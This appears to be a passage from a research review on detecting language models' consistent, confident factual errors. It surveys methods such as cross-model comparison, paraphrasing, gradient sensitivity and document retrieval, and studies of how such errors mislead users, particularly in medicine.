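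Chauhan tested the taxonomy on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. One dataset, PopQA, asks about subjects of varying popularity. Chauhan predicted that questions about popular subjects would fall mostly in the entrenched cell and those about obscure subjects in the confabulation cell. Depending on the model, 53% to 87% of the questions about popular subjects and 38% to 50% of those about obscure subjects fell in the predicted cell.

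This support is weaker than it seems, because the popular, obscure and intermediate groups add up to 499 questions and so must include the ones that the models answered correctly. Correct answers also tend to be probable and stable, and models know more about popular subjects, so many of the answers in the entrenched cell could be correct. The four combinations still usefully describe what each score can detect, but PopQA doesn't show how often each type of error occurs.

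Another dataset, SelfAware, contains unanswerable questions, so the right response is to decline. The three models made something up 88% to 93% of the time, and nearly every score dropped to about chance. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.33 on SelfAware. Chauhan attributes the drop to confident fabrications that the models repeat. However, the agreement score used to sort GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers required an exact match and was zero on every question, so the sorting doesn't show that these models repeated their fabrications.

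Chauhan also trained probes for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. On SelfAware, a probe of the final layer scored 0.43, while one at layer 8 of 32 scored 0.63. Only layer 8 remained clearly above chance after a correction for testing four layers. The middle of the network may therefore contain a trace of the error that is missing, or harder to read, at the end.

### Errors that persist across prompts

Repeating one prompt is a narrow test of how consistent a model's error is. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, and re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. They call an error a confabulation if no variation produces a right answer or an expression of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the word to mean almost the opposite,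 so "persistent error" is a clearer name.

An error is persistent if the model's answer stays wrong across every variation, even if the wrong answer changes, as when a model confidently gives a different false birthday each time. Many persistent errors are therefore not consistent, which may explain why seven uncertainty-based detectors initially missed similar shares of persistent errors (34%) and errors that some variation corrected (36%).

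When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once about most of the errors that had been persistent. The detectors missed 50% of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the correctable ones. The 50% figure is imprecise because the remaining group was small and the detectors varied widely. But a higher miss rate for persistent errors makes sense, since the instruction had removed the cases in which the model expressed doubt.

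The uncertainty-based methods that read internal states detected persistent errors best, and those that relied on stated doubt did worst. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' tests, where probes also had an advantage.

### Right answers that count as consistent errors

A faulty benchmark can make a right answer look like a consistent error. If the reference answer is wrong or out of date, a model that consistently gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time. A detector that rates the model's answer as certain is then correct, but the evaluation counts this as a failure.

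Wrong reference answers would distort the results more for better models. If 2% of the reference answers in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will appear to make 20 consistent errors. A still larger model will appear to make the same 20, so wrong reference answers could explain part of the flat trend that Tan and colleagues found across model sizes. They reviewed 300 of the grades by hand and disagreed with only one, but they don't report separately checking whether the reference answers were true.

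Benchmarks of this kind can contain faulty references. In the audit of six labs, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* excluded two of its 41 questions from some analyses because they conflicted with their source documents. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found label errors throughout 15 popular benchmarks. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems after the researchers revised the questions to remove such errors, so bad labels explain only some of the apparent failures.

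It is possible to estimate how many bad labels would be needed to explain Tan and colleagues' results. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that label errors unrelated to a detector's score can only pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that a share a of the supposed consistent errors are really right answers, and that they score like other right answers. Then:

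measured AUROC = (1 − a) × true AUROC + a × 0.5

Bad labels may have exaggerated the drop in performance on consistent errors, but they are unlikely to have caused all of it. Suppose each detector were really as good on consistent errors as on inconsistent ones. To explain the drop, bad labels would then have to make up about 25% of the consistent errors for probes trained on the same dataset, 43% for P(True) and 75% for token probability. No share would be large enough for semantic entropy. These shares should match, because all the detectors were scored against the same labels.

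The grader can also introduce errors when the references are correct. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic grades with human judgments of 900 answers. The human annotator found no factual errors in 499 of them. GPT-5.4 marked 381 of those 499 as hallucinations when prompted to check whether the reference supported everything in the answer, but only 76 when prompted to check whether the answer was factually correct. The first prompt led it to mark down answers for true details that a short reference left out. Tan and colleagues' grading prompt explicitly allows such details, which should protect their results from most of this problem.

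Older evaluations often graded answers by word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced those grades with a language model's judgments and found that some detectors had looked much better than they were. For Mistral-7B on a set of real Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and semantic entropy's from 0.84 to 0.73.

Santilli and colleagues explain how answer length can cause this inflation. A long answer usually has a low total probability and overlaps less with a short reference. The detector and the grader may then both mark a long, correct answer as wrong, and their shared mistake counts as a success for the detector. Random label errors have the opposite effect. When *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) flipped 15% of labels at random, detectors appeared worse than on clean labels. Tan and colleagues used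 a language model as the grader and averaged the log-probability over the answer's tokens, so length should affect their results less.

### Larger and newer models

Developers of closed models don't release internal states, so outsiders can't test probes on those models. They can test detectors that use agreement or, on some models, token probability. Studies of this kind cover models from 2024 to early 2026 but not the flagship models of late 2026.

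Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analysed what appear to be the same GPT-4.1 answers that Zhang, Tang and colleagues used to study stable preferences. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent, but the two had similar overall accuracy.

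Some of that consistency comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content under every order for only 56% of them. For the rest, what looked like a stable belief depended at least partly on the order of the options. A test that repeats one prompt would miss this kind of error, but shuffling the options could reveal it.

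Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight samples on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Opus figure represents only about 15 errors, some of which may be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all missed six of the questions, including one for which the key lists B and every model chose D.

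Chauhan's results on TriviaQA also fit the trend that Tan and colleagues found. The best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 on GPT-4o and 0.66 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models may no longer make the errors that are easiest to detect. Incorrect reference answers could also have contributed, because they account for a larger share of the apparent errors when a model makes fewer real ones.

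Reasoning can increase consistency too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four wrong samples give 12, 12, 12 and 15, the collision is 6/12, or 0.5.

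Reasoning raised the average collision in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the average collision rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%.

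A reasoning model may therefore make fewer errors but repeat its remaining errors more often. Token probability is not a dependable substitute for agreement here. A higher probability for Qwen3-8B's final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on, so a detector tuned in one mode could rank answers backwards in the other.

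## Checking against other models, reworded questions and outside sources

When a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, sampling it again adds no information. A useful check has to add new information, such as another model's answer, the model's answer to a reworded question, a measurement of the model's weights or a document. These checks vary widely in the resources they need, and each catches consistent errors from some causes but not others.

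### Comparing answers across models

Hamidieh and colleagues score a model's answers partly by how much they differ from the answers of other models. They ask every model the same question and measure how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, where 1 means identical. The score has two parts:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model gap = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

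Total uncertainty is the sum of self-disagreement and the cross-model gap. Suppose a model's own answers are identical but have an average similarity of only 0.4 to other models' answers. Its self-disagreement is 0 and its gap is 0.6, so its total uncertainty is 0.6. A second model's answers vary more, with an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.4 to other models' answers. Its self-disagreement is 0.5 and its gap is 0.1, so its total is also 0.6. A sampling detector would flag the second model's answers but not the first's. The totals are equal because the similarity among a model's own answers cancels out of the sum, which leaves one minus its similarity to other models' answers.

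Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

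| Task | Self-disagreement alone | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.325 | 0.278 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.220 | 0.195 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.533 | 0.503 |
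| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.391 | 0.335 |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.681 | 0.609 |

Total uncertainty did better on all ten tasks. The largest AUROC gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA. The cross-model gap separated right from wrong answers best when self-disagreement was low, which is where sampling detectors fail. Even among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had a significantly larger cross-model gap than right ones. The method needs only text, so it works on commercial models. On the short factual questions in SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

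The gain was small on TruthfulQA. When the system withheld the most uncertain fifth of its answers, accuracy on the rest was 73% with total uncertainty and 75% with self-disagreement alone. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak result to questions with several valid answers, which make models differ even when they are right. Misconceptions that all five models share would also reduce the gain, because the models would agree on the wrong answer.

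Sampling from five models means running five models. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheaper check in which a second model only reads the first model's answer. The score is the answer's perplexity under the second model:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens)

Perplexity depends on p, the probability that the second model gives to each token. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a perplexity of 50. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that date a low probability.

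On the academic questions in MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. On trivia without supporting documents, it did slightly worse than the model's own entropy, at 0.75 against 0.78. It failed badly when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B, which had nearly equal accuracy, on trivia with documents, with an AUROC of 0.42 against 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

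Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers takes more computation but works better. This method had an AUROC of 0.90 on grade-school word problems, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, but the two methods were almost equal on MMLU. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct was close to guessing on three of the four tests.

The results of these experiments don't list consistent errors separately. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, which uses a second model's hidden states, is still the most direct evidence that another model helps detect them.

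### How often models make the same mistake

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a set of résumé ratings. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

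Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This makes it harder to choose a verifier, because the most knowledgeable models also make the most similar mistakes.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors, but that percentage has a different denominator from the figures above. Suppose one model makes 100 consistent errors, and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly. On the other 30, the second model gives the first model's wrong answer to 18, including 10 where it does so in every sample. Elliot Kim and colleagues would report 18 out of 30, or 60%, because they consider only questions that both models get wrong. Tan and colleagues would report 10 out of 100, or 10%, because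 they include the questions that the second model gets right. They also used short free-text answers, which leave more ways to be wrong than three options do.

Tan and colleagues' percentage is more useful for estimating how many consistent errors a second model could expose. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model gave 750 unanimous answers, 50 of them wrong. Suppose the system gives these answers only when a second model agrees, and the second model agrees with 630 of the 700 right ones. If the second model repeats 5 of the 50 errors, the error rate among the answers given falls from 6.7% to 0.8%. If it repeats 25, the rate falls to 3.8%. In both cases, the system also withholds 70 right answers.

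The low overlap may not hold for two strong models, since Tan and colleagues' verifier was much larger than the model it checked and probably answered many of the questions correctly. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14 (71%). About 38% would match by chance, given how often each model picked each letter when wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed. The samples are small, and a wrong answer key would also make models appear to share an error.

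Asking many models doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Similar correlations appear when models grade answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, and a stronger one among the most accurate. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows the effect of this:

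effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 reduce error only about as much as 3.5 independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues recommend first grading a small trusted set of examples to learn which mistakes the judges share.

Cross-model checks should therefore work best on errors that come from one model's training data or post-training, or from an early mistake in its response. *HACK* found that two models' errors on questions they can both answer seldom coincide, so another model has a good chance of catching those too. Popular falsehoods are much harder to catch this way because every model learns from text that contains them.

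### Rewording the question

Some consistent errors depend on how the question is worded, and these can be detected without a second model because rewording the question may change the answer. *SAC3*, the source of the 3691 example, compares a model's answers to several versions of the same question.

Hazel Kim and colleagues divide confident errors by whether rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings ever produces the right answer. If so, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Errors that none of these changes corrects are the persistent ones described earlier, which the paper confusingly calls confabulations.

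When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were correctable, so most wrong answers didn't prove that the model lacked the fact. But for a typical correctable error, only 5 of 30 paraphrases led Gemma 3 12B to the right answer, and only 4 of 30 led Llama 3.1 8B to it. A majority vote over the paraphrases would still choose a wrong answer or have no clear winner.

Rewording is thus more promising for detecting errors than for correcting them. If 4 of 30 paraphrases produce the right answer, ten chosen at random will include at least one of those four about 82% of the time. The answers would then disagree, which might never happen if the original question were simply repeated. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels, so this method would need about as many answers as semantic entropy, but the paraphrases would also have to be written.

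The study doesn't establish how well such a detector would work. Kim and colleagues needed the reference answer to tell which paraphrases had succeeded, and a detector wouldn't have it. They also tested only questions that the model first got wrong. Rewording can change right answers too, and each change would cause a false alarm. In *HACK*, for example, Greenland's polar bear became an Arctic fox.

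Rewording a question can reveal errors caused by the prompt, including those that depend on the order of multiple-choice options. It may also reveal a misleading association if the new wording avoids the words that trigger it. It won't help if the model associates a falsehood with the subject regardless of the wording. The methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected far fewer persistent errors than correctable ones. Those that relied on uncertainty corrected about 30% of correctable errors but only 4% of persistent ones.

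### Measuring how firmly the weights support an answer

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look in the model's weights for the difference between a fact and a repeated error. The training loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. If each setting of the weights is a position in a landscape, and the loss is the height at that position, then training moves downhill into a valley.

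Liew and colleagues suggest that a fact learned from many different contexts sits in a flat valley, where a small change to the weights barely alters the loss. A stable error memorised from a few noisy examples would sit in a narrow, steep-sided valley. Both valleys can be equally deep, so the model gives both answers with the same confidence, and the difference appears only when something disturbs the model.

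Measuring the steepness directly would take too much computation for a large model, so the method estimates it from the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer. For "Who directed *Inception*?", this is "Christopher Nolan".
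2. The detector calculates the gradient g for the tokens of that name, using only the weights in the model's last block of layers.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then calculates a new gradient, g′.
4. It combines the length of the first gradient with the change in direction:

score = length of g × (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′)

If g has a length of 1 and the noise barely changes its direction, giving a cosine similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If g has a length of 4 and the cosine similarity falls to 0.5, the score is 2, and the answer is more suspect.

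To test the method on repeated errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the questions with highly consistent answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Best of six other methods | Gradient sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
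| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The "best of six" column includes semantic entropy. Gradient sensitivity came first every time, but its lead was clear only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

The test set also seems to contain questions whose sampled answers vary. The 0.76 on Natural Questions came from discrete semantic entropy, which would have an AUROC of 0.5 if the samples for every question agreed. The set is therefore less strict than Tan and colleagues' set of consistent errors, so the results are not directly comparable. Liew and colleagues also labelled answers by their textual similarity to a reference, which is less reliable than grading by a strong model.

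The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Calculating gradients takes more computation than reading a hidden state, and the method works only for answers built around a name. If the hypothesis of Liew and colleagues is right, the check should detect errors memorised from sparse or noisy text. They warn that it may also flag rare facts, since a model memorises those from a few examples too. A popular falsehood appears in many contexts, as a well-known fact does, so the valley around it might be equally flat.

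### Checking claims against documents

Outside evidence can correct an error that a model repeats however the question is worded. A typical fact-checking system splits an answer into separate claims, searches for passages about each one, and has a judge model decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A short program can also serve as the outside source. For example, it can show that 3691 is prime by checking that none of the 17 primes below 61 divides it.

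Each step can go wrong, and a judge model that relies on memory makes many mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot fake entries in bibliographies. Three models detected 73%, 72% and 66% of the fakes that another language model had written. Two models missed the same 30 fakes, and the paper suggests that catching these may require looking them up in a database.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five judge models that cost 0.5% to 10% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They matched or came close to a full language-model judge on factual errors and conflicts with a supplied text. They did worse on faulty logic and ignored instructions, where they often made mistakes with high confidence.

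Retrieving documents doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, retrieving documents for every trivia question raised accuracy from 54% to only 72%. Hazel Kim and colleagues found that methods using external knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, though other methods corrected far fewer. They suggest that correction depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

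### Searching for evidence against a unanimous answer

A search can also look specifically for evidence that an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues built such a check for the medical question-answering system in which 100 of 746 unanimous votes were wrong:

1. The model writes search queries that might support a different answer or contradict the unanimous one.
2. The system retrieves medical documents with those queries.
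3. The model answers the question eight more times with the documents in its prompt, along with an instruction to play devil's advocate.
4. The score is the share of the eight new answers that keep the original choice.

With Qwen3-8B on three medical benchmarks, the new majority answer differed from the original unanimous answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. The documents caused these changes. On MedQA, the devil's-advocate instruction alone overturned none of the 746 unanimous votes, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1% of the wrong ones. The score's AUROC on the unanimous questions was between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with exactly 0.5 for agreement.

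The practical gain is modest because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. At the most favourable of those rates, withholding every overturned MedQA vote would remove about 27 wrong answers and 21 right ones, lowering the error rate from 13.4% to 10.5%. At the least favourable rates, the error rate would fall to 12.3%. The check also took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers.

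Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons a model gave when all its answers agreed, on the theory that a model repeating a misconception will justify it differently each time. For example, the model always said 3691 wasn't prime but gave different divisors. On medical questions from MedQA, the comparison predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Combining it with the counter-evidence and the answer's token probability raised the AUROC to 0.73.

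### Why searching only when the model is unsure misses confident errors

Because searching takes time and money, many systems search only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. As in the example of 1,000 questions, this leaves the confident errors unchecked.

Xie and colleagues found that even when the released Qwen3-4B searched whenever its confidence was below 0.9, searching raised its accuracy on trivia by only 10.6 percentage points, compared with 17.8 when it searched on every question. Most of the missing 7 points must come from questions the model answered without searching because it was at least 90% confident. The supervised fine-tuning described earlier recovered most of the loss, but a fully confident error would still pass under any threshold.

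The same problem arises when a system consults a second model only if the first model's answers seem uncertain. Hamidieh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for doing this, because the cross-model gap is most informative when a model's own answers agree with each other.

An operator can avoid the problem by using criteria other than confidence to choose which answers to check. For example, a pharmacy system could look up every drug dose, and any system could check a random sample of its unanimous answers.

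### When the sources repeat the error

Outside documents can correct errors caused by a model's misleading associations or a badly worded prompt, because neither changes what the documents say. Popular falsehoods are harder to correct, since some of the documents will repeat them.

Suppose 80% of the passages on a topic state a myth and 20% correct it, as in the earlier example. If a search returns five of these passages at random, there is a 94% chance that most of them state the myth. A judge that follows the majority would confirm the model's error, and a second model trained on similar text would probably repeat it. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five passages contains the correction, so a system that looks for contradictions is more likely to catch the error than one that counts supporting passages. However, such a system would also flag many true claims that someone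 disputes online.

Real search engines don't return passages at random, and a system can restrict itself to sources such as medical guidelines or court records. The check then depends on how good those sources are, and someone has to choose them without relying on how many documents or models agree.

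## Whether confident errors do the most harm

When the semantic entropy paper appeared in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar said that the most dangerous AI failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". The remark comes from the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, a press release that gives no figures to support it. One way to test it is to split expected harm into three factors:

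expected harm = number of errors × chance that someone acts on an error before anyone corrects it × cost of acting on it

Consistency can affect the first two factors, but it isn't necessarily connected to the third. "Confident" can describe a detector's score or the wording a user sees. A consistent error has a low uncertainty score, but an arbitrary error can be worded just as confidently. Someone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday only once would have no sign that asking again would produce a different date.

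### How much expressed confidence changes what people do

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) estimated something close to the first two factors. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded English openings 66% of the time. On a separate set of exam questions, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5% chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The equivalent figure for Japanese was 11.7%.

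However, Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones. An arbitrary error can therefore mislead someone even when it is stated plainly.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, isolated the effect of a displayed confidence score. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots, saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more, and judged whether the verdict was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. The typical wrong verdict came with 27% confidence in one version and 50% in an overconfident version, which also gave right verdicts higher scores than the first did. During the first ten trials, participants accepted 48% of wrong verdicts in the first version and 62% in the overconfident one.

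By the last ten of 50 trials, those figures had fallen to 18% and 19%, because participants learned the right answer after every trial and adjusted. They could adjust because the scores still separated right verdicts from wrong ones almost perfectly. Feedback would help much less with consistent errors that score the same as right answers, because people couldn't use the scores to tell which answers to reject.

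Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't get immediate feedback on whether its answer is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five science, logic and probability questions with a language model. When instructed to always argue for the wrong answer, the model persuaded people 48% of the time without feedback and 21% with it. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment measures its persuasiveness, not the effect of stated confidence. It still shows that people can keep following an assistant that is wrong every time.

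Other results suggest that confidence has a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The effect was statistically clear (partial eta squared of 0.12) but amounted to only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Users may not notice tentative wording. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated the chatbots as confident even when the wording was tentative. In some serious cases, such as a child with a high fever, they were less willing to follow the advice than those ratings would suggest. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length didn't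 make it more accurate.

Expressed confidence increases reliance, but people already rely heavily on answers that express no particular confidence. This supports Farquhar's claim mainly for systems that show users when an answer is uncertain. Without such a signal, users trust consistent and arbitrary errors about equally.

### Whether a low score stops people checking

People are less predictable than a system that searches only when its uncertainty is high. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Those who saw no uncertainty information agreed with about 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones.

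Other participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Scores for each step reduced the estimated chance that someone clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search from 34% to 25%. None of the displays made participants significantly more accurate. The experiment shows that displaying uncertainty can make people check less. It doesn't prove that a low uncertainty score stops them checking, because it compared ways of displaying uncertainty, not high scores with low ones.

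A good track record may also discourage people from checking answers. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. People could trust consistent errors for the same reason, since most of the answers around them are right.

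People who know least about a question are the most likely to accept an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 36% when they were most sure. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers accepted 62% of a chatbot's incorrect answers in ambiguous cases.

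General warnings don't tell people which answers to check. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested detailed risk warnings on 500 people. The warnings lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on one. In a poll the paper cites, 32% of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year, so many people could be exposed to errors.

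### Medical errors that recur

Some of the best-documented systematic errors are in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Bischof and colleagues that used real patients' medication lists. One task was to find drug combinations that can prolong the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle. Prolonging it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. Established decision-support systems identified 85 such risks. GPT-4 identified 8, and 19 when the researchers asked specifically about this type of interaction.

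GPT-4 thus had a systematic blind spot that a more direct question only partly corrected. It also made arbitrary errors, since its output varied when the researchers repeated identical queries. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its scores don't show how current models would do on this test.

Consistent answers can also hide a bad treatment recommendation. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the same recommendation for a heart-valve patient in all ten runs on the same data, while smaller models tended to contradict themselves. If a consistent recommendation is wrong, a doctor who asks again gets false reassurance, whereas a doctor using one of the smaller models would at least see conflicting answers.

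Some systematic errors repeat beliefs that medicine has abandoned. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four commercial models nine questions about discredited ideas of racial difference. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, the models gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and a measure of kidney function. Omiye and colleagues based their questions partly on misconceptions that medical trainees hold, and a trainee who holds one has little reason to check an answer that repeats it.

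Other errors were once correct advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confident rationale can make outdated cancer advice harder to detect, because the rationale may cite evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

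A single false source can also mislead users of several chatbots. Swedish researchers invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then described it as real. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among them. Someone who checked one of those three chatbots' answers against the other two might have found that they agreed.

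The number of people misled depends on how often a model gets a question wrong, not on whether its wrong answers match. If 1,000 people ask for a birthday that the model hasn't learned, nearly all of them get a wrong date, even though the dates differ. When the wrong answers match, people who compare them also get false confirmation.

### Severity and numbers

Uncertainty scores don't measure how much harm an error would cause. A model whose answers to a dosage question vary between 5 and 50 milligrams could cause much more harm than one that always wrongly says 3691 isn't prime. Arbitrary errors can also be more common than consistent ones, though Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

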